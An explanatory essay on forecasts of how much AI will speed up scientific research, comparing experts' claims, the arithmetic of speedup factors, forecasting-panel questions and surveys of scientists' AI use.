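# Forecasting the speed of AI-driven science when experts disagree

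## The disagreement about how much AI will speed up science

Scientists use AI to search the literature, predict the shapes of proteins, write analysis code, prove theorems and, increasingly, run whole computational studies. Experts disagree widely about how much this will speed up science. Some expect a century of progress within a decade. Others expect gains that will barely affect the economy for years, and a few think AI could slow science down.

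These claims are easier to compare when expressed as a *speedup factor*, which is how many times faster something gets done with AI than without it. Ten years of progress in one year is a speedup factor of 10, or 10x. A factor of 1 means that AI makes no difference, and a factor below 1 means that it slows the work down. Much of the difficulty arises because the comparison is always with a world without AI, which nobody can observe.

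### What the main forecasters have claimed

The best-known forecast comes from Dario Amodei, a former biologist who runs Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. In the extracts that Lockwood annotates, his October 2024 essay "Machines of Loving Grace" predicts that AI would compress the next 50 to 100 years of progress in biology and medicine into 5 to 10 years. Amodei called this the "compressed 21st century". It implies a 10x speedup if 50 years shrink to 5 and 100 shrink to 10, but the figures allow anything from 5x (50 years in 10) to 20x (100 years in 5). The 5 to 10 years begin only once "powerful AI" exists, by which Amodei means, roughly, systems that match the best human experts in most fields and run in very large numbers.

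He thought even a thousand years of progress in 5 to 10 years was possible, but he was "very skeptical that we can get 100 years in 1 year". His doubt must be about how abruptly the acceleration can begin, since fitting a thousand years of progress into ten would mean at least a hundred in one of them. Lockwood, who agrees with Amodei here, reads it the same way.

Anthropic launched Claude Science, a research workbench built on its models, at an event in San Francisco on 30 June 2026. Amodei said there that he did not expect the compression within two years but that it might come in a decade, according to a Fast Company report that Asharq Al-Awsat carried in Arabic. *Anthropic says Claude can run science experiments now* (Buntz, 2026) quotes him from the same day on whether AI would become a general-purpose scientific collaborator: "I can't be confident, because we don't know the future,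 but I'm optimistic." By August he sounded bolder. CBS News' *Anthropic is betting AI can help conquer disease* quotes a post in which he wrote that curing most human disease would be possible in "~5-10 years". In November, after Anthropic listed its shares, he repeated the century-in-a-decade claim but added that "all we have are early results", as quoted in Open Magazine's *Can AI Deliver 100 Years of Medical Progress in 10?* (2026).

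These statements may be consistent, depending on whether the August timeline starts in August 2026 or when powerful AI arrives, which is unclear from the quoted post. If it starts in August 2026, most disease would become curable between 2031 and 2036, which fits poorly with "might come in a decade".

The forecast rests partly on observation. Anthropic's *Introducing our Science Blog* (2026) describes the "early stages" of the compression, in which AI helps mathematicians find new proofs and single researchers run analyses that once took a dedicated team. Those are real changes in how people work, but none of them shows biology going ten times faster. The forecast also extrapolates from the steady improvement of AI models to powerful AI within a few years. The 10x figure itself comes from argument. Amodei reasons, for example, that a tiny number of researchers make most of the great discoveries,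 often the same people repeatedly, which suggests that skill matters more than luck and that a large supply of skill would bring many more discoveries. The pattern he describes is real enough, but it would also appear if early success brought those people better laboratories and more money. Anthropic also has a commercial stake in the forecast. CBS News found much the same promise about curing diseases in the prospectus for the company's share sale.

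Noah Smith, an economist who writes the newsletter Noahpinion, argued in October 2026 that the next few decades will probably be an amazing time for science, though AI might eventually run into diminishing returns. His case is mostly that AI can overcome constraints on human research, such as the scarcity of talented researchers. Smith cites Ekerdt and Wu (2024), who estimate that the expansion of the US research sector lowered average researcher ability by 37% to 53% by drawing in less able people. He argues that AI agents avoid this limit because more chips mean more agents, and that an agent can take in a literature that a human scientist needs decades to master.

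Smith acknowledges that his case has less observational support, calling the results so far "very minor, preliminary efforts". His most concrete example is an OpenAI project in which thousands of agents analyzed data on how gene disruptions affect cells in the mouse brain. The research team estimated that people would need months to a year to do comparable analysis one disruption at a time. The agents reproduced human analysts' earlier findings and found additional leads, which still need laboratory testing.

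Smith expects AI to remove nearly all the time that scientists spend on theory. This supports his argument less than it seems to, because removing that time would save little if theory is, as he says, typically the short part of the cycle (Watson and Crick needed about a year to work out the structure of DNA once they had the data). He also grants that humans may remain essential for long-term conceptual thinking, though he would bet against that lasting much longer.

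Daron Acemoglu, an economist at MIT and a Nobel laureate, doubts that AI will have large effects within ten years. In *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024) he estimated that it would raise total factor productivity, the output an economy gets from a given amount of labour and capital, by no more than about 0.66% over a decade. He multiplied the share of the economy's tasks that firms could profitably hand to AI in that time (about 4.6%) by the average cost saving on those tasks (about 14%). The savings figure comes from experiments with workers who used language models from 2023 or earlier, while the 4.6% is an extrapolation about how fast automation will pay for itself. The calculation takes little account of science. Acemoglu set aside the possibility that AI would transform research because he judged advances on that scale unlikely within ten years, so the 0.66% estimate is not evidence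 for or against that judgement.

Thomas Wolf, a co-founder of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, responded to Amodei in a March 2025 essay. He feared that instead of a compressed century the world would get "yes-men on servers", obedient assistants that answer well but never ask the question that overturns a field. Wolf noted that developers test their models on questions with known answers, and he expected this kind of training to keep producing excellent students. He argued that breakthroughs come from a willingness to doubt what everyone else takes for granted. Smith points to an OpenAI model that has since solved important open problems in mathematics, computer science and theoretical physics, which is much more than a good student does. But people had already posed those problems, so the results barely address Wolf's main worry that AI won't ask such questions itself.

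In *Could AI slow science?*, Princeton computer scientists Kapoor and Narayanan (2025) raise the possibility of a speedup factor below 1. They observe that the number of papers published has grown enormously while progress has not kept pace. They extrapolate that AI will increase production further and argue that this could make matters worse.

Many researchers hold intermediate views. Agrawal, McHale and Oettl (2026), in *AI in Science*, model AI as a tool that improves scientists' search through possible combinations of ideas and materials, rather than as a replacement for scientists. They expect larger gains in data-rich biology than in physics, where informative anomalies are rare, and larger gains in designing things than in coming up with questions. MIT FutureTech's *Can Academic Science Keep Up with the AI Frontier?* (2026) compares the laboratory leaders' predictions and describes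 the group's own attitude as "cautiously ambivalent".

### Three questions in one

Some of this disagreement is less direct than it appears, because the forecasters are often answering different questions:

- How capable will AI become, and when?
- How much faster will AI of a given capability make research go?
- How soon will people benefit, for instance from a treatment that they can actually get?

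A confident answer to one of these questions is little evidence about the others. Amodei is very confident about capability. He says in Patel's interview *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"* that models have improved about as he expected, give or take a year or two, from the level of a smart high-school student to the beginnings of PhD-level work, and beyond that in programming. Patel treats the spread of AI through the economy as a separate topic. Wolf's objection is also about capability, since he doubts that current methods lead to the right kind.

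Someone could accept all of Amodei's claims about AI capability and still expect little change in research, because of bottlenecks. A *bottleneck* is a step that limits the whole process because other steps cannot substitute for it. If a laboratory can test ten molecules a week, it will still test ten a week when an AI system designs a thousand a day, though the ten may be better chosen. *AI After Drug Development* makes this case for medicine. Mahajan, who wrote it and works for a company that uses AI to develop cancer therapies, thinks that a shortage of drug candidates is not what holds up new treatments. Others see bottlenecks in work that AI can help with. Jonah Cool of Anthropic and Grace Huynh of the Allen Institute, a biology research centre in Seattle, told Fortune (2026) that their agents tackle the analysis, annotation and coordination that can stretch research projects into years.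 Everyone in this argument accepts that bottlenecks exist, but they disagree about which steps are bottlenecks, and the answer may well vary by field.

Steps that AI cannot speed up also set a *ceiling*, the highest speedup factor that research could reach however capable AI became. Two of Amodei's fellow speakers at the June event gave figures that can be used to estimate one. Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug company Novartis, said that the time from choosing a drug candidate to the end of the process could shrink from 12 years to seven or eight, a speedup factor of 1.5 to 1.7. Anthropic's *The Briefing* (2026) lists him as a member of Anthropic's board. Lotte Bjerre Knudsen, who led the research behind the drugs Ozempic and Wegovy, said that a trial may need 20,000 people and run for five years, with two years for recruitment alone. She thought that AI could speed up the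 paperwork and expected a considerable saving overall, but found it hard to imagine getting below five years. If five years is also the minimum for Narasimhan's 12-year process, the ceiling is 12 divided by 5, or 2.4x.

The 2.4x figure does not refute Amodei's 10x, because 2.4x refers to the time a single drug takes and 10x refers to the amount of progress per year. An industry in which every drug still takes eight years could deliver ten times as many drugs if it had ten times as many good candidates and could find the patients and the money to test them.

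The time each drug takes does greatly affect how soon people benefit. A cure that exists in a laboratory in 2032 might reach patients around 2040. In August, Amodei claimed that curing most disease would be *possible* within the period, which is weaker than saying that doctors will be doing it. At the June event, Chris Boerner, who runs the drug company Bristol Myers Squibb, worried about people confusing the two, and warned against raising expectations about ending cancer that the industry could not meet.

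Separating the questions also narrows the disagreement between Amodei and Acemoglu. The decade Acemoglu forecasts ends around 2034. If the compression comes in 2036, as Amodei's more cautious remarks allow, both could be right about science, though they would still disagree about much else.

### Why no past case settles it

The obvious way to choose between these forecasts is to look at the effects of earlier technologies. In *Why AI will not speed up science (yet)*, Blekhman compares AI to the computer. In 1987 the economist Robert Solow remarked that the computer age was visible everywhere except in the productivity statistics. Firms had spent heavily on information technology, but measured productivity had not grown. Blekhman sees the same pattern recurring with AI. US productivity growth did pick up in the second half of the 1990s, then faded in the following decade, so a sceptic can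 cite the long wait and an optimist the eventual boom. This evidence is also about firms, so we can learn little from it about laboratories.

Zubair Jandali, who leads Anthropic's commercial work in health care and life sciences, draws a more recent parallel between laboratory research and software development, where AI went from completing lines of code to working with growing independence (MedCity News, 2026). The comparison has some merit for computational work. But a programmer can run code and learn within seconds whether it works, while a biologist may wait months for results from cells or animals.

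Drug researchers have met this kind of analogy before. In 2007 Andy Grove, the former head of the chip maker Intel, complained that the drug industry lacked the urgency of his own. The medicinal chemist Derek Lowe replied that the human body, unlike a chip, has no designer, and he later named the mistake the "Andy Grove Fallacy". Buntz set this history beside Amodei's answer, which was to "basically agree" that biology is messy but deny that AI is just another engineering technology. Amodei sees it as a general-purpose technology that can make sense of the mess. If he is right, no earlier tool is a fair comparison, because microscopes, sequencing machines and computers each sped up some steps and left the thinking to people. That is a reasonable point, but it leaves both sceptics and optimists without precedents to support their case.

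Even the effect of past technologies on the speed of science is hard to measure. Smith lists several studies from before the current wave of AI which found that ideas were getting harder to find and papers were becoming less disruptive. By these measures, research productivity fell during the same decades in which computers spread through laboratories. Computers may have done little for science, or they may have prevented a much steeper decline. Nobody can rerun those decades without computers to find out, and anyone who tries to work out AI's speedup factor afterwards will face the same difficulty.

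Without a decisive precedent, readers have to decide whose judgement to trust. One test is *calibration*, which is how closely the probabilities a person states match how often the events happen. About 70% of the things that a well-calibrated forecaster calls 70% likely come true. The statements above, including Amodei's and Knudsen's, cannot be scored this way because none of them came with a probability. *Superforecasters* are generalists with a record of accurate predictions in forecasting tournaments, where people put probabilities on many questions about world events and the organisers score the results. Most of them, however, have never trained an AI model or run a clinical trial.

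## What it means for science to go faster

A speedup factor means little until the forecaster says what AI is speeding up. In arguments about science it can be any of the following:

- *Time on a task*: how long a researcher takes to write code, search the literature or analyse a dataset.
- *Output*: how many papers, datasets or drug candidates researchers produce.
- *Validated discoveries*: findings that hold up when other people check them.
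- *Benefits*: things that people outside research can use, such as a new treatment.

Science can speed up at one stage without speeding up at the next. Suppose AI halves the time a laboratory needs for each paper, and the laboratory publishes twice as many. The speedup factor is 2 for both work and output. If the extra papers are wrong or add nothing to what people already knew, the factor is still 1 for discoveries and benefits.

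Something close to this happened during the COVID-19 pandemic, when researchers wrote more than 400 papers on using AI to diagnose the disease. Nobody seems to have timed the work, but fitting a model to existing data was presumably much faster than running a conventional clinical study. According to a review that Kapoor and Narayanan cite, none of the papers produced a clinically useful tool because their methods were flawed.

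Time and output are the easiest to measure, so most measurements of AI in research are of time savings and paper counts, while Amodei's forecast is about discoveries and cures.

### The production-progress paradox

Kapoor and Narayanan argue that AI could slow science. They base their argument on the gap between output and discovery, which they call the production-progress paradox. The argument has four premises, and some are much better supported than others.

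They start from a claim few people would dispute, that scientific production has grown rapidly. The number of papers published each year rose about 500-fold between 1900 and 2015, doubling about every 13 years. The seven countries that spend the most on research and development quadrupled that spending between 2000 and 2021.

They then claim that progress has not kept up. Their best-known evidence comes from the economist Nicholas Bloom and his colleagues, who define research productivity roughly like this:

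research productivity = growth rate of whatever the research improves ÷ number of researchers

If crop yields keep growing at 2% a year while the number of crop researchers doubles, research productivity has halved. Bloom's team found declining research productivity in the economy as a whole and in semiconductors, agriculture and medicine, where they tracked transistors per chip, crop yields and life expectancy.

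One weakness is that the result depends on measuring progress in percentages. Growth of 2% adds 2 units to a yield of 100 and 4 units to a yield of 200. If the number of researchers also doubles, each adds as many units as before, and the decline disappears. It isn't obvious which measure is right. Life expectancy also depends on much besides research, such as smoking and access to doctors. And the finding is about progress *per researcher*, so science as a whole could still be moving at a steady pace. Kapoor and Narayanan largely accept this last point. They think the decline relative to inputs is very clear and the overall trend is less clear.

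Michael Park and his colleagues found that the share of papers that are "disruptive" has fallen over the decades. They count a paper as disruptive if later papers that cite it tend not to cite the works it cited, on the theory that a real breakthrough makes its predecessors unnecessary. But citation habits have changed over the same period, and this alone could produce the trend. The measure also implausibly classes the paper on AlphaFold, the AI system that predicts protein shapes, as not disruptive. Some critics attribute the apparent decline to a plotting error, though Park's team disputes this. Even if the finding is right, the number of disruptive papers published each year has stayed roughly constant.

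Other evidence supports the same conclusion but has similar problems. Patrick Collison and Michael Nielsen asked scientists to compare Nobel-winning discoveries from the 1910s to the 1980s, and the scientists rated the early ones about as important as the later ones, even though funding had grown enormously. Matt Clancy found that the share of Nobel-winning work published in the 20 years before the prize dropped from 90% in 1970 to 50% in 2015. That could mean that scientists are making fewer great discoveries, or only that they wait longer for the prize. The studies are good evidence that science gets less from each researcher and each paper than it used to, but weaker evidence that science has slowed down.

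The next premise is that overproduction contributes to the slowdown. Scientists can only read so many papers, so when more are published they stick to famous ones and miss unfamiliar ideas. Universities reward what they can count, which encourages safe projects. Rzhetsky and colleagues found that biomedical researchers concentrated on molecules already considered important, and did so more over time. These mechanisms are plausible, but it is hard to tell how much of the slowdown they explain. A rival explanation is that scientists made the easy discoveries first. Kapoor and Narayanan reply that new tools keep opening new fields, each with its own easy discoveries, so a lack of easy discoveries can at best explain slowdowns within fields. Which explanation is right matters a great deal for AI, because if ideas are simply getting harder to find, a large supply of cheap research labour is what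 science needs.

Finally, they expect AI to increase production more than progress, which they compare to adding lanes to a highway when the delay is at a toll booth. They report that machine learning had already led to errors in more than 600 papers across 30 fields before chatbots arrived, and that journals rarely check the code behind a paper. But several projects already use AI to look for errors. AI might also relieve the shortage of attention, since an AI agent can read papers that no human would get round to. The authors are more pessimistic about this because existing search tools such as Google Scholar seem to have concentrated attention on well-known work. They don't think a slowdown is inevitable, and they say it may not happen in every field.

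The argument is too uncertain to establish a speedup factor below 1, but it is a good reason to ignore any forecast of faster discovery based on the number of papers.

### Counting the years saved

A forecaster who has chosen one of the four meanings still needs a baseline, which is how long the same thing would have taken without AI. For tasks, experimenters can create one by randomly assigning some researchers to work with AI and others to work without it. This doesn't work for a discovery, because it happens only once.

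A recent case from mathematics shows how much an estimate of AI's speedup can depend on when the discovery would have happened without AI. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had developed with Claude. The hypothesis is a 167-year-old conjecture about how the prime numbers are spread out. On the same day, according to Dagens PS's *AI-beviset för Riemannhypotesen håller*, the Italian mathematician Alessandro Masullo presented a separate proof that he had worked on for nearly twelve years without AI. If Masullo's proof is correct, AI did not bring the discovery forward. If it is wrong, nobody can say whether a proof without AI would have taken another five years or another century.

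The arithmetic is simple once someone supplies a baseline. Suppose a discovery would come in T years without AI, and AI brings it forward by s years. It then comes in T − s years, and the speedup factor is the first time divided by the second:

speedup factor = T / (T − s)

For a discovery due in ten years, this gives:

| Years saved | Years until the discovery | Speedup factor |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 1.1x |
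| 3 | 7 | 1.4x |
| 5 | 5 | 2x |
| 8 | 2 | 5x |
| 9 | 1 | 10x |

The speedup factor grows slowly at first and then very fast as more years are cut from a wait. Cutting three years from a ten-year wait would be wonderful for someone with the disease, but it is only a 1.4x speedup. Going from 5x to 10x saves just one more year, though the difference sounds enormous.

The factor is also sensitive to the baseline, T. Even a team that knew AI had saved it three years would need to know T to calculate the factor, which is 2.5x if the discovery was five years away without AI and 1.1x if it was thirty years away.

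The size of a speedup also depends on the date from which it is measured. Suppose powerful AI arrives in four years and makes all research ten times faster from then on. A discovery that would otherwise take ten years has six years of work left at that point. That work now takes 0.6 years, so the discovery comes 4.6 years from today. Two people who agree on every detail of this scenario could still give different speedups, 10x if they measure from AI's arrival and about 2.2x (10/4.6) if they measure from today.

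### How a claim becomes a forecast

The claim "AI will soon do mathematics at the highest level" is too vague to be proved wrong. To become a forecast, it needs a specific event, a deadline and *resolution criteria*, which are rules fixed in advance for judging whether the event occurred. People can then assign probabilities to the event, and others can score them.

The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to make and combine predictions, has done this on a large scale since June 2025 with its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, or LEAP. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* that 339 experts answered at least one of the first three surveys: 76 computer scientists, 76 people from the AI industry, 68 economists and 119 specialists in AI policy. The institute also surveys 60 superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the public. It plans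 to run the surveys monthly for at least three years, and it pays experts up to $2,000 a year plus prizes for accuracy. The median expert spent 44 minutes on each survey.

The participants differ somewhat from the people the institute invited. About 28% have ties to effective altruism, a movement in which concern about AI is common, compared with 14% of those invited. Only 8% work at leading AI labs, compared with 18% of those invited. Murphy and colleagues adjusted the weights to correct for this, and the main results barely changed. A bigger limitation for forecasts about science is that none of the four expert groups consists of biologists, chemists or doctors, so the panel, which knows a lot about AI, presumably knows less about what delays experiments.

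Several LEAP questions about science involve different meanings of "faster". In one, the experts expected the share of papers that engage with AI across physics, materials science and medicine to rise from 3% in 2022 to about 30% in 2030. This is a forecast of how researchers will work, and it is compatible with almost any speedup factor.

Another question, which comes closer to measuring benefits, is what share of the sales of recently approved US drugs will come from drugs discovered with AI methods that became available after 2022. The median expert said 25% for 2040, but a quarter of the experts said 10% or less and a quarter said 50% or more. The superforecasters, who usually expect less from AI than the experts do, said 45%. A high share would not show that medicine had sped up. If AI discovered half of all new drugs but the total number stayed the same, patients would get new drugs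 no faster than before, though the drugs might be better.

The question closest to validated discovery concerns the Millennium Prize Problems, seven mathematics problems for which the Clay Mathematics Institute has offered $1 million each since 2000. The Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts* words the question as the probability that AI will "solve or substantially assist in solving" one of them by 2027, 2030 and 2040. The median expert answered 10%, 20% and 60%. The experts disagreed widely about 2040, with an interquartile range (the middle half of the answers) of 30% to 81%.

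### When exactly did AI solve the problem?

Those answers date from 2025. On 8 September 2026, OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) presented a proof that the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, can break down in finite time. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) reports that 10,000 AI agents directed by OpenAI's mathematicians found the proof, and that it has passed a check in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer verify every step. A solution to the Riemann hypothesis, another of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, followed in November.

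AI has probably done by 2026 what the median expert gave a 10% chance of happening by 2027. One such surprise shows little about the panel's overall accuracy, since events with a 10% chance do happen. Whether AI has done it depends on what counts as solving a problem, which is why forecasts need resolution criteria.

One possible criterion is a proof that specialists have checked. Reports conflict on whether the Riemann proof meets it. International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that two Lean specialist organisations certified both the proof and the formal statement of the problem on 21 November. Lean confirms only that the code proves the statement it is given, so a person has to check that the statement is the right one. Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems* (2026) claims that nobody outside the team had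 reported doing this. The first account is more specific, and the same newspaper's earlier *Prime-number puzzle & fluid equations* also mentions the certification, so the proof has most likely met the criterion.

A second possible criterion is the award of the prize. According to Dagens PS, the Clay Institute requires publication in a qualifying journal, then at least two years of scrutiny and broad acceptance among mathematicians. By that criterion, no result that appeared in autumn 2026 could count before late 2028, so a forecast for the end of 2027 would be false. The institute's president has told reporters that the rules come from "a pre-AI era", and the institute has not decided whether Alpöge can receive the prize money.

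The forecasting site Metaculus uses a third standard. Its question *When will AI solve a Millennium Problem?* (2024) requires an AI system "operating independently" and publication in a peer-reviewed journal. The Riemann proof would probably not count as independent, because Alpöge chose the approach and steered Claude towards it. OpenAI's agents worked autonomously but under human direction, so people could argue for a long time about whether they operated independently.

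In June 2026 the median forecast on that question, from 17 Metaculus forecasters, was December 2035. This is slightly earlier than LEAP's medians imply for its question, even though LEAP's is looser. If the probability rose steadily between 2030 and 2040, LEAP's medians would put it at 50% in about 2037 or 2038. We can't learn much about the effect of the wording from this comparison, because the Metaculus forecasters were few and had seen another year of AI progress.

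LEAP gives its panellists detailed criteria with each question because people who had only the short version that ends up in newspapers could disagree by two years or more about when the event happened.

The Riemann proof also complicates the idea of a validated discovery. It runs to about 17 million lines, and Alpöge admits he does not yet fully understand the parts that Claude worked out. Mathematicians may now know the hypothesis is true without knowing why. Kapoor and Narayanan have a similar worry about the natural sciences, where AI models can predict well without explaining anything. They cite the Earth-centred model of the universe, which predicted the planets' movements very accurately. A forecaster who thinks understanding is the point of science should include it in the criteria, perhaps by requiring that several mathematicians outside the project can explain the proof.

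### Votes are not probabilities

The LEAP question closest to Amodei's forecast went wrong. It described three scenarios for 2030. In the "rapid" one, AI does years of research in days and weeks and independently develops new cures for cancer. In the "slow" one, human-run laboratories still produce almost all genuine breakthroughs. The institute first reported that the average expert gave the rapid scenario a 23% chance and the slow one 28%.

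*A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* (2025) pointed out that the question asked what percentage of LEAP panellists would choose each scenario at the end of 2030, not how likely each scenario was. The critic compared this to an election, in which a candidate forecast to win 55% of the vote might have a 70% or 90% chance of winning.

The two numbers can easily differ by a factor of two. Suppose a panellist gives rapid progress a 10% chance. She expects 80% of the panel to vote "rapid" if it happens. She expects 15% to vote that way if it doesn't, since people read such descriptions very differently. Her expected vote share is 0.1 × 80% + 0.9 × 15%, or 21.5%, which is close to the panel's 23% but more than double her own 10%.

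No official statistic will ever show which scenario came closest to reality, so the institute relies on the panel's own later judgement, which allows it to reward accurate answers. One of the report's authors, speaking personally, defended the method, arguing that the results could still be read as the probability that each scenario would match reality best, since methods like this one draw on the wisdom of crowds. The critic was unconvinced that panellists would have understood the question that way.

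The Forecasting Research Institute eventually corrected both the report and its public announcement, *Introducing LEAP*. They now give 23% as the share of panellists whom the average expert expects to choose the rapid scenario. The new wording is accurate, but it means that LEAP has no published probability for the scenario that most resembles a compressed century.

The critic originally made a different complaint, that even the slow scenario assumes a lot of progress and might push people's answers upwards. The author replied that panellists only had to pick the *best* match, so the slow option also covers anything slower. That answers the logical point, but it doesn't show whether the descriptions influenced people. Testing that would require giving some panellists a different version.

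### Rewriting "a century of biology in a decade"

Amodei's forecast has none of the ingredients that the Millennium question has. Nobody has listed the contents of the next century of biology, and the clock starts only when powerful AI arrives. No rewriting can capture everything he means, but the following questions cover much of it, and each could be settled:

1. In 2027, a scientific academy asks 30 biologists to list 40 unsolved problems and to estimate when researchers would solve each one if AI stayed as it is. Take the problems with a median estimate between 2047 and 2127. By the end of 2037, will independent laboratories have confirmed solutions to at least half of them?
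2. Will the US Food and Drug Administration approve at least five times as many new drugs from 2037 to 2041 as it did from 2021 to 2025?
3. Will the age-adjusted US death rate from cancer in 2045 be less than half of what it was in 2025?

The first question is about discoveries. With a full 10x speedup, problems expected to take 20 to 100 years would be solved between 2029 and 2037, so requiring only half of them is generous to Amodei. The question replaces the baseline that nobody can observe with one that biologists write down in advance. Their estimates may be poor, and laboratories may work on problems because they are on the list, but nobody can adjust the baseline afterwards.

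The other two questions are about benefits, and they allow several more years because trials take time. Neither depends on whether AI was responsible, which would be very hard to judge, so other causes could affect the answers. For instance, a regulator could loosen its standards, or cancer deaths could fall because fewer people smoke.

All three use fixed dates. Someone who wants to stay closer to Amodei could make them *conditional forecasts*, which apply only if powerful AI exists by a certain year, but "powerful AI" would then need its own resolution criteria.

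Splitting the claim into separate questions also lets people express views they couldn't express by agreeing or disagreeing with the slogan. Someone who expects AI to solve biology's problems but clinical trials to stay slow might put 60% on the first question and 5% on the second.

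## What studies of AI in research have measured so far

Nobody will know the answers to those three questions for a decade or so. Until then, forecasters can use surveys, chat logs and a few experiments. Most of this evidence is about how long tasks take, and AI companies produced much of it by studying people who use AI, often the companies' own products.

### Seven hours a week and a growing backlog

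*AI in Science: Early Insights* (Codreanu, Imas, Mateos-Garcia and colleagues, 2026) is one of the broadest studies. Google, Google DeepMind and MIT FutureTech published it in September 2026. It combines a survey of 637 researchers in the US and UK with about 15 million anonymised interactions with Gemini, Google's AI model, and an inventory of more than 2,600 specialised models for tasks such as predicting protein structures.

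The survey respondents reported saving just under seven hours a week on average, most of which they put back into research. Someone who works 45 hours a week and saves seven does work that would otherwise take 52 hours, a speedup factor of about 1.16x.

Some of the saved time goes on checking. In *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments*, Hall quotes Codreanu as saying that 89% of those who save time spend more than a tenth of it checking what the AI produced, and 46% spend more than a quarter. If the seven hours don't already allow for this, someone who spends a quarter of them on checking saves five and a quarter hours net, and the factor falls to about 1.12x. How long checking takes depends on the field. A mathematician can check a proof against formal rules, but a biologist has to make a predicted protein and test it to find out whether it works.

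About 44% of respondents said their main bottleneck had shifted in the past two years towards later stages of research, such as running experiments and collecting data. In addition, 41% said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, a figure some accounts have rounded up to "nearly half".

The backlog figure fits the idea that AI produces hypotheses faster than laboratories can test them, but it is weaker evidence than it looks. Untested ideas stay on a list until somebody tests them or gives up on them, so some lists would have grown over two years anyway. We can't tell how many, because the survey has no comparison group of scientists without AI.

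A longer backlog also doesn't mean that discovery has stalled. A laboratory can choose better experiments from a longer list, unless the extra ideas are poor and hard to tell apart from the good ones. In an interview for Gamble's *The Next Bottleneck in AI for Science* (2026), Codreanu says his team did not look at the quality of the hypotheses, although he suspects that many are worth considering. Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026) treats the validation of AI-generated ideas as the biggest question that research agents raise for science funders.

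The answers about ambition are harder to interpret. Most respondents said AI had broadened research agendas and raised ambitions, but about half said it encouraged safer projects in their own work. Both could be true if AI makes it easier to see what other fields are doing and to carry out the obvious next project. The answers about safer projects somewhat support Thomas Wolf's worry about obedient assistants, though scientists' impressions of how AI has changed their own choices are not very reliable.

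Google recruited the respondents through online panels, and Hall points out that this may have drawn in too many frequent AI users. About 47% said they used AI tools intensively in their research, and 7% said they used them rarely or never. If the panels overrepresented frequent users, scientists as a whole probably save less than seven hours on average.

The Gemini logs do not rely on people's memory. They show which tasks scientists bring to AI, and that people in scientific occupations use it more than their share of employment would predict. However, they cannot show how long the same tasks would have taken without AI. The same is true of Anthropic's *AI for scientific discovery* (2026), for which the company's economics team analysed 207,000 research sessions with Claude. The team also included scenarios for how AI could accelerate research, which are forecasts rather than measurements.

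### OpenAI's survey and the ten-year discovery

OpenAI's main productivity figure is much higher than Google's. In *Science at the Frontier*, a report dated 6 November, Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026) studied academics in a programme that gives scientists free access to OpenAI's best models. They classified 580,186 scientific messages that 1,819 members sent between 20 August and 22 September, and surveyed 251 people.

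EconoTimes' *OpenAI Survey Finds 97.6% of Respondents Expect AI to Speed Discovery* (2026) reports that respondents estimated matching the amount and quality of their current work would take 1.9 times as long without AI, averaged over eight kinds of research work. They estimated almost three times as long for programming and about twice as long for coming up with ideas, according to UA.News' *More than two-thirds of scientists used ChatGPT to search for ideas*.

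The 1.9x and 1.16x figures could both be right, because the first covers particular kinds of work and the second covers a whole week. Suppose a scientist uses AI for about eight hours of a 45-hour week, on work that would otherwise have taken fifteen. Her speedup on that work is 1.9x, and she saves seven hours. Without AI, the whole week's work would have taken 52 hours instead of 45, so her overall speedup is 1.16x. The example shows how a large speedup on assisted tasks can shrink once the rest of the week is included. Nobody has shown that this explains the difference between the two figures, and the two samples differ in other ways.

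Reading and acquiring knowledge made up 27.7% of the average scientist's messages to AI, and writing and communication another 26.9%. Requests for AI to carry out research from start to finish made up 0.4%. This figure may understate the use of research agents, since a scientist who wants one could well use a different tool. Scientists followed about a third of requests by asking for clarification, checking or revision, though this excludes any checking they did outside the chat.

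OpenAI also asked about discovery. It told respondents to imagine an important discovery in their field that would take ten years without AI, and asked how much sooner AI would bring it. The formula for converting years saved into a speedup factor gives the following:

| Answer | Share of 250 respondents | Speedup factor |
|---|---|---|
| 7 to 10 years sooner | 21.6% | 3.3x or more |
| 3 to 6 years sooner | about 50% | 1.4x to 2.5x |
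| Sooner, but by less than 3 years | about 26% | below 1.4x |
| Not sooner | 2.4% | 1x or less |

On this question, 72% of scientists expected AI to save at least three years. This is more informative than the headline figure of 98% who expected AI to speed up discovery at all, which would include someone who expected to save a single month. The median respondent is in the three-to-six-year group, so the typical scientist in this sample, which is favorable to AI, expects a speedup of between 1.4x and 2.5x.

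This result is consistent with Amodei's 10x. A tenfold speedup that begins in four years would bring a ten-year discovery forward by 5.4 years, which falls in the three-to-six-year group. A respondent who expected a modest speedup starting now and one who expected a compressed century starting in 2030 could therefore have given the same answer. To distinguish them, OpenAI would have had to ask about several discoveries with different baselines, such as five, ten and thirty years. A thirty-year discovery, for example, would take fifteen years with a steady 2x speedup but 6.6 years with a 10x speedup that starts in four years.

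Respondents were also asked to guess about the future, but many of them have no particular expertise in how AI will develop, so their answers are best read as a summary of mood.

### Who answered

The larger problem with the OpenAI survey is selection. Respondents had to apply for access to ChatGPT for Academic Researchers and then agree to take part in a survey about AI, and scientists who find AI useful were more likely to do both. The programme also began at selected institutions, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT for Academic Researchers*. The 1,819 people in the message sample sent an average of about nine scientific messages a day.

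Surveys can overstate how much AI speeds up research if the scientists it helps are more likely to respond. Suppose a university has 1,000 scientists, and AI doubles the pace of 200 of them but makes no difference to the other 800. The average speedup factor is 1.2x. Half of the first group join the programme and answer the survey, but only one in twenty of the second group do. The survey then has 100 people who report 2x and 40 who report 1x, for an average of 1.7x. The estimated gain is more than three times the true gain, even though every respondent told the truth.

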